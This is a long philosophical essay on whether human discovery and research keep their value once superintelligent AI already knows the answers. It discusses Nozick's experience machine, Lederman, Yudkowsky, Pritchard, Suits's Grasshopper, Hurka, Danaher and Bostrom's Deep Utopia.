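*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have used findings like these. They argue that if there is no widespread preference for reality once the thought experiment is described fairly, Nozick's argument fails. His argument does look weaker than it once did, because a preference that falls from 84 to 45 per cent when the story changes is poor evidence for a theory of what makes life good.

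But the stories about Boris don't favour hedonism as much as they seem to, because they offer him much more pleasure in the machine than in reality. Someone might believe that reality is good in itself and still think that this much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them, or 90 per cent, said he should choose the real life. Most of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or still thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

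The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a design mistake severely undermines this result, because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. The complaint is fair, but participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

The freebie problem is harder to answer. If two lives are equally happy and only one is real, choosing the real one sacrifices no happiness and is the better choice if hedonism turns out to be false. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it. So Rowland's result shows that people give reality some weight, but not that they would give up much pleasure for it.

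The philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2000) instead tried to explain the preference away. He argued that pleasure lies behind the formation of all our desires, including the desire to live in the real world, so that desire is no evidence that anything besides pleasure is good for us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who knowingly turn down the more pleasant life seem to be a counterexample, unless they have unconscious desires for which there is no evidence. Even if Silverstein were right about where our desires come from, his conclusion wouldn't follow, just as arithmetic wouldn't be false or uninteresting if people had first learned to count because it helped them trade.

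Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement distorts our intuitions about the experience machine. A real life of writing novels and making discoveries helps other people and a simulated one doesn't, so we may be calling the real life better for the person when we only mean that it is morally better. This objection loses its force with the result machine, because readers get their novel and patients get their cure. Moral concern would tend to make people accept that machine, so any remaining reluctance would be better evidence that doing things matters to them.

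*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, by Arrieta Zefferino, tests the question by having participants choose for somebody else. By this measure, 42 per cent treated a person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22 per cent as depending only on beliefs, and 29 per cent as depending on both. The design in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), which appears to belong to the same experiment, concerns a man called Alex, who would like two economics books with handwritten notes from their authors and will get either the genuine notes or undetectable fakes. Participants decide how much of Alex's cash bonus they would give up to get him the genuine ones, even if he will never know. The choice is less far-fetched than Nozick's tank and involves real money.

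All these studies concern pleasure, truth, or contact with the world and the people in it. None of them tested the result machine, so they give only indirect evidence about how much people would give up to do something themselves when they could have the same result without doing it. Status quo bias could distort answers to that question too. Today's mathematicians, for example, may overvalue solving problems by hand because they grew up doing it. But status quo bias can hardly explain why plenty of people who grew up on supermarket bread now bake their own. A hedonist would say that they bake because they enjoy it, and for some of them that is surely the whole explanation.

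In 1989 Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. That puts him close to the objective-list theorists, who would not use a survey of people's wishes to settle what is good for them.

### Plugging in and having the answers arrive

Nozick asks whether you would plug into the experience machine, and if you say no, your life goes on as before. You can't opt out in the same way of a world where superintelligence already knows the answers. A mathematician can refuse to use an AI system, but refusing doesn't restore her chance to be first or make anyone need her work again.

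In another respect, the comparison with the machines makes her position sound worse than it is. She still has her friends, her body and her judgement, and she can work on the theorem by hand, whereas the experience machine would keep her in a tank. A problem-solving machine lives her life for her only to the extent that she hands things over to it, or that her life consisted of being needed to solve problems.

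De Brigard's story is the closest in these studies to a change that people never chose. In it, participants learn that somebody plugged them into a machine without asking. Many of them would rather stay, but they could consistently say that whoever did it had wronged them.

The wrong in De Brigard's story is that somebody took control of a person's brain without her consent. Nozick introduced his machines partly to allow for wrongs of this kind. If more than experience matters to people, then treating them well requires more than making sure they feel fine, and forcing someone into the tank would be wrong however much she enjoyed it.

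An AI company that publishes a proof does nothing like this to the mathematician. To show that the company has wronged her, someone would have to show that the chance to find the proof was hers in something like the way her body and her choices are hers. Nozick's machines don't help to show this, and his argument about property and inventions elsewhere in the book is separate. The machines give her a reason to want to find the proof herself, but that isn't enough to give anyone else a duty to leave it unfound.

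## Finding out what someone else already knows

Rediscovery is working out for oneself something that another mind already knows. For example, a mathematician might do all the work of proving a theorem by hand after a machine has published it. The value of rediscovery depends on whether a discovery is worth less when someone else has made it first. Lederman grew up believing that it is, and in his essay on ChatGPT he explains why he changed his mind.

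### Scott, Fleming and the alien

Lederman grew up in a home where scientists were heroes, and polar explorers were heroes to him too. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dog sleds. Robert Falcon Scott had hoped motor sledges would help him, but he gave up on them and hauled his supplies the rest of the way on foot. In January 1912 he saw the black dot of Amundsen's flag on the ice. He was devastated, and he died on the way back.

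Amundsen's success stopped Scott from being the first to reach the South Pole, but it didn't make Scott's journey any shorter or easier. If being first is also what makes discoveries valuable, then no one will be able to gain that value once machines have made all the remaining discoveries. Lederman thinks this is the best argument a pessimist could make about discovery, and part of him would like it to be true.

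He rejects it because of an example in which an alien had already found penicillin before Fleming did. Only who was first changes, and Fleming has the same joy, understanding and patients. If his life seems just as good, being first can't have added much to it.

Fleming is still the first human to find penicillin, and nobody competes with aliens, but being first among humans doesn't seem to matter much either. Suppose a village pharmacist had found it ten years before Fleming, told no one and left the notes in a drawer. Historians would give the pharmacist some of the credit, but Fleming would have saved just as many people, and it would be odd to say that his life had gone worse. The work of the mathematician William Shanks also suggests that being first matters little. In 1873 he published π to 707 digits, calculated by hand, but he made a mistake at the 527th, so the rest were wrong. He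 also spent years calculating the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, a table that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. Lederman feels sad when he thinks about Shanks, and the fact that nobody had beaten Shanks to his table doesn't make those years look much better spent.

The example is less reassuring about a world where the answers are already known. Someone today who had never heard of penicillin and worked it out for herself would save nobody, because every pharmacy already sells it. She would have the joy and the understanding, but she would not have solved anyone's problem, so by Lederman's own standard, which is what a discovery brings about, hers would matter much less than Fleming's. So the example supports his conclusion about being first, but that conclusion also implies that people will lose something when machines have already solved the problems.

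Lederman accepts this loss but counts it as a loss of service, not of discovery. His claim about discovery is therefore narrower than it first seems, because although people lose little by coming second, they may still lose a lot if nobody needs what they found.

A person who rediscovers a published theorem is more like Scott reaching the South Pole than Fleming discovering penicillin, because nobody needed Scott to get there. One reader of Lederman's essay suggested that most mountaineers wouldn't enjoy a climb any less if a person or a robot had made it before them. Lederman replied that he had asked someone who had climbed Everest, and was told that climbers disagree about many things but generally think it very special to do something first. Lederman admits that this is one data point.

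### Two proofs a month apart

Suppose Ruth proves a theorem in March and publishes it. Clara, who works alone in another country and hasn't heard about Ruth's proof, proves the same theorem in April in much the same way.

Ruth has priority, and nothing Clara does can change that. But if Ruth had caught flu in February, Clara might have been first with exactly the same work, so priority is a strange thing to count towards the quality of that work. It makes more sense as a rule for awarding credit, and it can also be evidence of ability. A cryptographer commenting on an essay about the joy of discovery wrote that finding things nobody else had found let him measure himself against something external. Clara can still measure herself against Ruth, as long as she and her colleagues are sure that she hadn't seen Ruth's proof. Once machines have published most answers, it will be hard for anyone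 to show that they worked without those answers.

Clara adds almost nothing to what other people know, except some extra confidence that the theorem is true. But Ruth contributed less than it seems, because in Dietz's sense she only gave mathematics the theorem one month early. Contribution depends on whose proof other people can use, so if Ruth had never shared hers, Clara would have contributed the whole theorem and Ruth nothing, even though Ruth found it first.

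A reader of Lederman's essay who posts as "bagel" asked whether Copernicus was a bad scientist because two Greeks had discussed a sun-centred system two millennia earlier. Doing good work, the reader wrote, means moving the ball forward and conducting yourself well. Lederman broadly agreed, but added that AI could threaten people who take comfort in making a small contribution. Most researchers have only ever expected to advance their field a little, and they can't do that if a machine has already advanced it further.

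Clara understands the theorem as well as Ruth does, and may understand it better. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026) emphasises that understanding comes in degrees, whereas most philosophers think knowledge doesn't. If Clara can say why the theorem fails without one of its assumptions and Ruth can't, Clara has more of the understanding that many mathematicians most want, even though she came second.

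The proof was also just as hard for her. It would have been easier if she had known that Ruth had a proof, even without reading it, because she would have known the theorem was true and wouldn't have spent weeks looking for a counterexample. Anyone working on a problem she knows a machine has solved gets this help whether she wants it or not. Her work is a little easier than finding the first proof would have been, but she has to keep going when she could look up the answer.

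On the night she finishes, Clara is as happy as Ruth was. In May she finds Ruth's paper in a journal, and whether she stays happy depends on what she was happy about.

### Why the stars shine

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Joy in Discovery* (2008) retells a story about a physicist out walking with his girlfriend. She remarks on how beautiful the stars are, and he answers that he is the only man in the world who knows why they shine. People tell the story about both Fritz Houtermans and Hans Bethe. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, accepts the physicist's euphoria but objects that it depends on nobody else knowing. He asks why a discovery should be worth less because someone else has the answer.

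He gives three explanations of the feeling, each less flattering than the one before. The first is that people struggle for years only with problems they can't look up, and the struggle gives them a deep understanding and the pleasure of seeing everything resolved at once. The second is that people overvalue whatever takes them effort, just as students who go through a harsher initiation think more highly of their fraternity. The third is that people want status, much as they want a bigger house than their neighbours have.

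If the first explanation is right, Clara should be nearly as happy in May as she was in April, because she had the struggle and still has the understanding. If the last is right, she should feel that Ruth's paper made her whole year a waste. Each explanation is probably partly true of most researchers, so they would be disappointed without thinking the whole year was wasted. Several of Yudkowsky's readers said they worked for status, and one of them doubted that people can simply decide to have better motives.

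Yudkowsky also argues that limiting the joy of discovery to whoever comes first leads to an absurd conclusion. If the universe is infinite, or keeps branching into new ones, somebody somewhere already knows the answer to any question that has one, so nobody could enjoy discovering anything. He recommends that people stop worrying about what others know, because anything you don't know is still a mystery to you.

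Lederman's alien example makes the same point without the speculative cosmology. Knowledge that we can't reach doesn't make our own discoveries less valuable. One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that someone next door is different, because that person "knows the answer and can tell you". A superintelligence could tell everyone, so neither example shows that its knowledge would leave the value of our discoveries intact.

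Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He says that each discovery usually offers the joy of telling your civilisation something new only once. He suspects that the prospect of this joy may be what keeps people working on one problem long enough to understand it deeply, and he notes that choosing an unsolved problem is a sure way to avoid spoilers. Another of his readers could no longer enjoy computer adventure games because he looked up the solutions online whenever he got frustrated. A superintelligence that answered everyone would take away the reward and make spoilers hard to avoid, so fewer people might reach the deep understanding that he thinks makes discovery worthwhile.

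School mathematics competitions suggest that this isn't inevitable. A reader of Lederman's essay spent years on contest problems and enjoyed them no less for knowing that somebody had already solved them and that other competitors were much better. The reader asked why an AI couldn't set beautiful problems for adult mathematicians too. Lederman replied that a future culture might value such problems as a kind of sport, but that few people working today do, since they find meaning in discovering the truth. Contests also have rules and a time limit that stop anyone from looking up the answers, and the competitors are usually school students, whom nobody expects to find anything new.

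### Being told why

Clara worked everything out herself, but most people who want to know why a theorem is true will ask someone. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, a term they use for anything we are told, not just statements in court. Nearly all of them accept that testimony can pass on knowledge, but they disagree about whether it can pass on understanding.

In *Seeing It for Oneself*, Pritchard (2016) imagines a woman who wonders why there are tides. An expert tells her that the moon's gravity causes them. She believes the expert, so she knows why there are tides. But she thinks of gravity only as whatever keeps people on the ground, and has no idea how the moon could move the sea. Pritchard says she lacks understanding and her curiosity shouldn't be satisfied yet.

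He doesn't think every question is like this. A police constable who has to find out whether the zebra at the zoo is a disguised mule can usually ask a trustworthy person who knows. Similarly, a machine's answer alone is enough for someone who wants to know whether a bridge is safe, but not for someone who wants to know why a theorem is true.

Pritchard goes further and argues that it is usually better to find things out first-hand. He imagines a scientist on the team searching for the Higgs boson who could easily watch the experiments but always prefers to be told the results. He thinks she lacks an intellectual virtue because she doesn't value intellectual autonomy. A critic could call this preference for first-hand discovery a fetish and say that only knowledge matters. Pritchard answers with the example of the tides, where knowledge isn't enough. This is a good answer where understanding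 is at stake, but a weaker one for the Higgs scientist, who might understand the results just as well from a report. Pritchard also accepts that wanting to see everything for oneself becomes a vice when it is extremely impractical.

The Higgs scientist doesn't have to be the first person to see the result. So if autonomy is good, it is still good when other people or machines already know the answer. This fits Lederman's view that understanding mathematics, or the nature of our existence, is plausibly good in itself, no matter who understood it first.

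There are two main arguments that one person can't give another understanding. One is that understanding is an intellectual achievement, and a person doesn't achieve anything by believing what she hears. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, explain that Pritchard thinks understanding has a special value that knowledge lacks, because understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement.

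In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett rejects both halves of the argument. If you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a piece of it, you understand at once what happened, but that isn't an achievement. And learning from experts can be hard work, since you have to grasp difficult concepts, interpret what the experts say and judge whether to trust them. He is right that understanding isn't always an achievement, but understanding a deep theorem is very different from understanding how a pillow got shredded.

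The other argument is that understanding consists of abilities, such as explaining something in your own words or saying what would have happened if the causes had been different. Alison Hills calls these abilities "cognitive control" and says they come from practice, so nobody can acquire them just by listening. Hazlett thinks they result from understanding and aren't part of it. He also denies that people always need practice to gain an ability. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test meat by comparing it with the muscle below their thumb. The muscle is as firm as rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger, and as firm as well-done meat when it touches the little finger. Anyone told this can do the test correctly the first time.

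Pépin's trick works because people can already judge how firm something feels. Somebody who has never studied algebra has nothing similar to build on when she hears a proof in algebraic geometry. Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside because it raises further questions, so his case against Hills is weakest for mathematics, the subject in which machines have gone furthest. He also sets aside moral understanding. Hills (2013) considers in *Moral Testimony* whether people should try to reach their own understanding of right and wrong instead of relying on what others tell them. Lederman similarly thinks that in philosophy people need to weigh the arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines find all the new arguments.

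### A tutor that knows the answers

Hazlett points out that explaining something is often a conversation in which the listener asks questions and raises objections. In his example, a father describing his daughter's personality won't say whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, but says she steals the show at dinner parties and then finds them exhausting. Hazlett thinks a listener can come to share a speaker's understanding in this way. If so, a machine tutor that can answer questions for as long as the listener likes could pass on a great deal of understanding.

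*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) warns that people don't come to understand something just because an AI has a sophisticated internal representation of it. They may also need instruction, exploration or practice, so publishing a proof is very different from teaching it. But a student who has been taught a theorem might understand it as well as its discoverer. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that we should judge whether someone knows something by how she came to believe it, but whether she understands it by what she has achieved. If the student can explain the proof, adapt it and find its weak points, it shouldn't matter that she had help.

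Yudkowsky would disagree, since he thinks that people who are told an answer can't get the discoverer's understanding unless they spend months studying the problem in its historical context. He gives no evidence for this, and a tutor could take a student through that context, including the false starts. The best tutors already make students do much of the work by setting an exercise, waiting, and giving a small hint when they get stuck. A student who learns a proof this way rediscovers parts of it, and she finds more of it herself when the hints are smaller. So a superb tutor could close the gap in understanding, but the student would still have to discover much of the answer herself.

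It couldn't teach her things that no human mind can grasp. Lederman says this is close to the core of his dread. He doesn't consider himself a star of human inquiry and can't follow every detail of the stars' work, but he understands enough to feel part of a joint effort. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

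One of Lederman's readers raised a more extreme case than the silent tutor, asking what would happen if an AI knew the value of BB(7) but refused to tell anyone until a human had worked it out. BB(7) is the longest that any program of a certain very simple kind, with seven internal states, can run before stopping. Lederman replied that a superintelligence might withhold answers if people needed something to work on. But he doubted that this would add much value, because working out the answer seemed to him like doing a hard sudoku, which is quite different from research.

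Comparing mathematics to sudoku is unfair in one way, because you can learn a lot about the world from a proof but nothing from a finished sudoku. But the comparison is right about how much a person contributes by finding the number, if the AI would have released it once people stopped looking.

### The dialects of Val Camonica

The summer after ChatGPT appeared, Lederman stayed with his wife's parents in Sellero, a village in Val Camonica in the Italian Alps. The valley's dialects have words for chestnuts at every stage of cooking, and chestnut porridge has one name in Sellero and another a few villages away. Every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people no longer speak the dialect, and they drive to the pastures too fast to name the places they pass.

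The older villagers grieve for all this, but they don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when people couldn't always be sure of a meal. Lederman uses this example to distinguish grieving for something from judging that the world is worse without it. Grief is a response to losing one thing that mattered, while the judgement compares two whole ways of life. He thinks he can reasonably grieve for human discovery and needed work and still believe that a future without them could be much better overall. In a reply to a reader, he says he wanted to show that many people's dislike of such a future is personal grief and not a well-founded belief that it would be worse.

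The distinction is sound, but the valley shows only that grief and improvement can go together. The villagers know what they gained, but Lederman still has to show that people would gain enough from superintelligence. He mentions love of family and friends, and new works of art. People already have their families and friends, so only the extra time and years with them should count as gains. Cures for diseases would count for much more.

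He also points out that young people in the valley don't wish that more of them had to stay and speak the dialect. But they never learned what the words for chestnuts meant to their grandparents. Their contentment is good evidence that they are happy, but little evidence of how much has been lost. The same will be true of children who grow up with machines that know everything.

Lederman's readers included mathematicians who thought their subject already had the values it would need. One said that beautiful mathematics inspires him because a human mind discovered it. Another reader quoted the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. On Thurston's view, a machine that publishes a proof nobody follows hasn't done the mathematicians' job. Lederman admires Thurston's essay but doubts that most mathematicians see their work this way, because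 being first matters so much to them. He admits that he has asked only a few. He hopes that future generations will pursue understanding for its own sake, but he doesn't expect that pursuit to console him, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not merely to acquire it.

Lederman's sharpest critic, Jason Polak, called a world without needed work a dreadful dystopia. Polak thinks most people can't find meaning without real objectives, and he would want at least some intellectual tasks whose answers only humans could find. Lederman has more faith in what he calls artificial projects, challenges such as running a marathon that people choose although nobody needs them met. He replied that academics may be worse than other people at getting meaning from hobbies, and that he climbs rocks without being particularly good at it and reads novels though he will never write one. But Lederman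 also has a job in which he tries to discover the truth, and Polak was asking about people who would have only hobbies.

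## Science as a game in Bernard Suits's Utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a society of people who have only hobbies, and he thought theirs would be the ideal life. His book *The Grasshopper* (2014, first published in 1978) is a dialogue about the insect in Aesop's fable who plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits sides with the Grasshopper against the hard-working ants and makes him a philosopher who would rather die than work. The Grasshopper explains to his disciples what a game is, and why people who had everything they needed would spend their lives playing, some of them at science.

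### Refusing the easy way

Wittgenstein held that games have no common essence, only a family resemblance. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, thinks Suits showed that Wittgenstein gave up looking for an essence too quickly.

Suits's definition of playing a game has four elements, and golf has all of them. The first is a goal that anyone could describe or reach without playing, which in golf is getting a ball into a hole. The second is the permitted means, such as hitting the ball with a club. The third is a set of rules that forbid quicker means, such as carrying the ball down the fairway and dropping it in. The fourth is the player's attitude of accepting those rules just because they make the game possible. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

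Winning at golf is a different goal from getting the ball into the hole, because a golfer can win only by following the rules. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026) quotes Suits's remark that a player who cheats to gain the pot is no longer trying to win, only to get the money.

The player's attitude matters because people often use slow methods against their will. In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford the machine he would prefer. He isn't playing a game, but a neighbour who owned a harvester and scythed because she enjoyed it would be. Similarly, a mathematician who works without AI is playing if she could ask it for the proof and chooses not to, but not if she simply can't pay for it.

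Suits's definition counts mountaineering as a game, since climbers choose not to take a helicopter to the summit, but it excludes Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which the Grasshopper calls a kind of dance. Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, complains that Suits took modern competitive sport as his model and looked down on children's play. This is a fair criticism of the definition as an account of the word "game". Hurka replies to such objections that a poor fit with ordinary English matters little if the definition picks out something unified and interesting. Suits's definition does so here, because anyone who does her own research when a superintelligence would supply the answer is turning down an easier way to reach her goal, whether or not we call this a game.

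### A house or an answer for the asking

In the Grasshopper's Utopia, machines do all the work and people operate them by thought. Yorke's *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (2019) lists the other details. Nobody lacks anything or wrongs anybody, people have solved all their personal problems, and they need no government. They have no art, because they have no hopes or defeats to make it from. They have also "acquired all the knowledge there is".

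Suits reasons that people work to get things they lack, so the aim of all work is a state in which no one needs to work. People in that state would do only what they value for its own sake, which Suits argues amounts to playing games.

Yorke compares the machines to Nozick's result machine. They grant whatever people wish for, which turns out to be a problem. The Grasshopper compares the residents to Alexander the Great with no more worlds to conquer. He says that a scientist who has finally solved a major problem can't wait to start on another, because success is "something to shoot at, not live with".

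Two residents, John Striver and William Seeker, find something to do. Striver wants to build, so he makes houses by carpentry, which takes more skill than ordering them by telepathy. He is playing a game because his goal is a finished house, which he could have at once by telepathy, but he rules that out so that he can do the carpentry.

Seeker wants to discover things, although the answer to every question is already known. His goal is to know the answer to some scientific question, and the quickest way is to ask for it. Instead, he forbids himself to ask and works it out by experiment and reasoning. He accepts this restriction because without it he would have no research to do. His experiments could be the same as those of a scientist who lived before the machines. They are moves in a game only because he now has an easier way to get the answer.

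The philosopher John Danaher, in his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), follows Yorke in distinguishing designed games, such as chess, from "games by default". Building a house, hunting for food and doing research all become games by default once machines can do them for people.

Seeker's story requires a small adjustment to Utopia. If every resident already knew everything, Seeker could not discover anything. The answers have to stay in the machines or in other people's heads, and nobody must tell him one by accident.

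Suits thinks games would bring back much of what Utopia had lost. Players can admire one another and share something, so love and friendship become possible again. Victory and defeat give artists a subject, and morality might return as sportsmanship.

### Difficulty, and loving difficulty

Suits held that playing games is the highest good. Hurka doesn't accept this, but he thinks playing good games is one good among others, and in *Games and the Good* he uses parts of Suits's definition to explain why.

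The rules of a good game make its goal hard to reach, and Hurka holds that difficult activities are good as such. Rock, paper, scissors has rules, but it isn't hard, so playing it has little value. Hurka measures the value of complex achievements in a deliberately artificial way. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every smaller goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected successes are worth seven units. Suppose instead that four small goals serve two larger ones, which serve a single goal at the top. The top goal is then worth seven units, the middle two are worth three each and the small ones one each, for a total of seventeen.

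A proof fits this pattern well, with the theorem at the top. A mathematician stopped by bad luck at the last step loses the seven units for the theorem.

The player's attitude adds a separate good. Hurka holds that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is also good, as when someone is pleased by another person's happiness. A golfer who accepts the rules because they make golf hard loves difficulty for its own sake. A professional who cares only about the prize money still plays golf but misses this good. Nobody in Utopia needs money, so it has no professionals, and Seeker would enjoy this good more reliably than a scientist who is mainly after a promotion.

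Tasioulas disagrees, arguing in his half of *Games and the Good* that the primary good of playing games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. For Seeker, the choice between them matters most if he fails. If achievement is the main good, his work has lost much of its potential value, but if play is, years of absorbing research that led nowhere might still have been worthwhile. Thi Nguyen finds much of the value of playing games in the aesthetic experience of striving. Hurka (2022) agrees that such experiences have value, but questions whether they explain as much as difficult achievement does.

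Hurka concedes that if two activities are equally hard and only one produces something good, that one is better, and not only because its product is useful. This matters more for science than for golf. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. Hurka thinks this person's activities were better in themselves if Venice survives because of him than if it is destroyed. For the same reason, he thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela.

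Utopia's residents could do everything doctors do, but if pushing a button cures every disease, their work would lack the value of curing someone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka thinks a perfect world cannot contain the good of producing good things that would not otherwise exist. He still thinks such a world could be better on balance, just as a world without pain might be better even though it would contain no compassion for real pain.

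Seeker's case falls between the chess player's and the doctor's. A checkmate is worth nothing in itself, but Hurka thinks knowing a scientific law is very valuable, and Seeker ends up knowing one. He could have learned it sooner by asking, so he didn't need to do the research to know it. However, Pritchard's example of the tides suggests that being told an answer doesn't always bring understanding, so research may give Seeker an understanding that asking would not.

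### The Grasshopper's last vision

At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines that the Strivers and Seekers can't bear to be only playing. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the machines' houses and that long-solved scientific problems still need solving. They turn public opinion against the machines and ban them, and eventually everyone forgets that building and research were games. If somebody convinced them of the truth, they would feel that their lives had been nothing. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes Suits as leaving the reader with a choice between delusion and oblivion.

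People who have forgotten the machines are probably no longer playing, though. Suits thought that someone could play a game without knowing it. Yorke recounts Suits's example of a businessman called Lovegold, who realises that he has been keeping a weak competitor in business because he enjoys competing. But Lovegold chose his obstacle, whereas a scientist born after the ban has never turned down a machine's answer, so she is more like the farmer who can't afford a harvester. If other people want her results and can't get them any other way, her work is needed in the ordinary sense.

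Suits returned to the worry in later writings, some of them unpublished, which Yorke has studied. He predicted that some residents of a newly founded Utopia would go mad or die from boredom. They would ease their withdrawal from work with "occupational methadone", acting out their old jobs. Those who learned to enjoy new and much better games would survive. Yorke objects that boredom alone doesn't usually drive people to suicide. Suits's prediction also makes Seeker's research look like treatment for people who haven't yet got over work.

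Tasioulas describes a similar unhappiness among people who keep their jobs. He thinks achievement is the core value of work, and that an achievement is more valuable when its end is more worthwhile. If society saved jobs by holding AI back, workers would know that a machine could do their work just as well and much more efficiently. They might keep feeling that their work was pointless, like people in the unnecessary jobs that the Soviet government created.

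Golfers don't mind that they could carry the ball, because they wanted the obstacle, whereas the worker in an invented job expected the product to matter. Two scientists could therefore run the same experiment and feel very differently about it. One enjoys finding things out and would do it anyway. The other's self-respect depends on other people needing her results, so she would be unhappy to hear that research is now a game.

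*All Play and No Work?* treats the second scientist's problem as a reason to slow AI development. It argues that the mere existence of AI systems would undermine the meaning and value of the work people still did. Many might also lose the incentive to do it, and people could lose their skills on a large scale. The paper rejects a retreat into games, which both Suits and Danaher recommend.

### Danaher's defence

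Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes a common reply to these fears, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) makes a case of this kind for a life built largely around games. In a shorter piece, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), Danaher accepts that a basic income could replace people's wages but not the purpose they get from their jobs. He argues that they should withdraw from work into a life of games, partly because work is structurally bad and technology is making it worse. An earlier essay on the IEET website uses Suits and Hurka to argue that such a life allows a kind of flourishing, though one that differs from traditional accounts of the good life.

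Yorke's main objection is that nobody today can tell what this life would be like. Suits urged people to start designing games for Utopia now, which suggests he didn't think the old jobs would be entertaining enough, but he never described the new games. Yorke also thinks people with endless time would tire of any game they could solve, and even of chess.

Danaher finds this standard too strict. People can enjoy a game until they have solved it, and then invent another. A machine's solution also doesn't spoil a game for people who can't understand that solution. This gives Seeker some hope, because a theorem remains a real puzzle if no human can understand its only known proof. But the puzzle may also be too hard for him. Hurka says a good game must be neither too easy nor so difficult that no one can succeed, and since nobody designed nature to suit human abilities, many scientific questions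 will make bad games.

The best argument for Seeker's game may be one that Yorke (2018) makes about games in general in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*. Yorke argues that people have capacities that only the right circumstances bring out. For example, nobody could become a mycologist in a world without fungi. Similarly, if nobody investigated anything, people would never use whatever abilities investigation calls for. Seeker's research keeps those abilities in use, whether or not anyone needs his results.

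### The answer at the back of the paper

A crossword is still worth doing when the solution is printed at the back of the paper, because hardly anyone does one to learn the answers. But a scientist wants to know the answer, so if she refuses the quickest way to get it, she seems either confused or not very curious.

Someone reading a detective novel wants to know who the murderer is, but she doesn't turn to the last page, because she wants to learn it by following the story. Seeker likewise wants to find out the answer for himself, and he could never do that once he had looked it up.

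Still, Seeker gives up more by refusing the machines' help than the other players do. It doesn't matter how long a golf ball stays out of its hole, and Striver can sleep in a machine-built house while he builds his own, but Seeker has to go without the answer until he finds it. If he wonders whether there is life on other planets, he could spend forty years not knowing and die before he works it out. The deeper the question, the more he gives up by waiting. Research therefore works best as a game when people can comfortably leave the question open, which is easier in pure mathematics than in most sciences.

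The rules of Seeker's game also clash with the ordinary standards of inquiry. A scientist who ignored a relevant published result would be careless, because anyone trying to discover the truth should use the best evidence available. Seeker has to ignore such results on purpose. He must also decide what counts as cheating, such as whether he may read old journals, let a computer do the algebra or take a hint. Research has never needed a rulebook for such questions, as golf has, but players could write one. Seeker could also check his answer with the machines when he finished, so that he didn't end up believing something false.

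He can play each problem only once, however. The Grasshopper advises Alexander to give the world back and start again, as chess players reset the pieces after each game, but nobody can choose to forget a proof she has understood. Children start out knowing no science, though, so each generation could rediscover much of it if it managed not to hear the answers first.

Research can therefore survive as a game that people play for good reasons and without deceiving themselves. They would keep the difficulty, the love of difficulty and probably much of the understanding. They would lose the part that Hurka conceded, producing something good that would otherwise be missing. Chess players kept playing after machines overtook the best of them, but people had never relied on chess for cures or bridges, as they have on research.

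A scientist who never cared much about being needed could play Seeker's game quite happily. One who did care would need another purpose, perhaps one of the deliberately chosen purposes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses, or would have to convince herself, like the people in the Grasshopper's vision, that the old problems still need solving.

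## Nick Bostrom's solved world

In Suits's Utopia, William Seeker can look up any answer, but he has to study it to understand it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where Seeker wouldn't even need to study. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a future in which people have built superintelligence safely, used it well, and learned to change their own minds and bodies as easily as they can change their surroundings.

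Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* as a week of lectures by a fictional version of himself. Students interrupt, the lights go out, and a dean stops the final lecture before the lecturer finishes. So the book explores its questions more than it answers them, but it describes its imagined situation precisely.

### From losing jobs to losing hobbies

Bostrom supposes that civilisation reaches technological maturity, meaning that it has nearly every capability technology could ever provide. Machines then do every job better and more cheaply than people. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and offers a fairly familiar remedy, in which schools and families teach people to live well at leisure, with hobbies, art, sport, nature and good conversation.

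Bostrom spends most of the book on "deep redundancy", which affects leisure as well. In a post-instrumental world, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, even in private life. Human nature also becomes fully malleable, so people can alter their moods, talents and desires. He calls this a "solved world", and he calls a world "plastic" if people can reshape it more or less at will.

People in a solved world could still want more than they have. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But neither could get a bigger yacht by working, because machines would do any work better.

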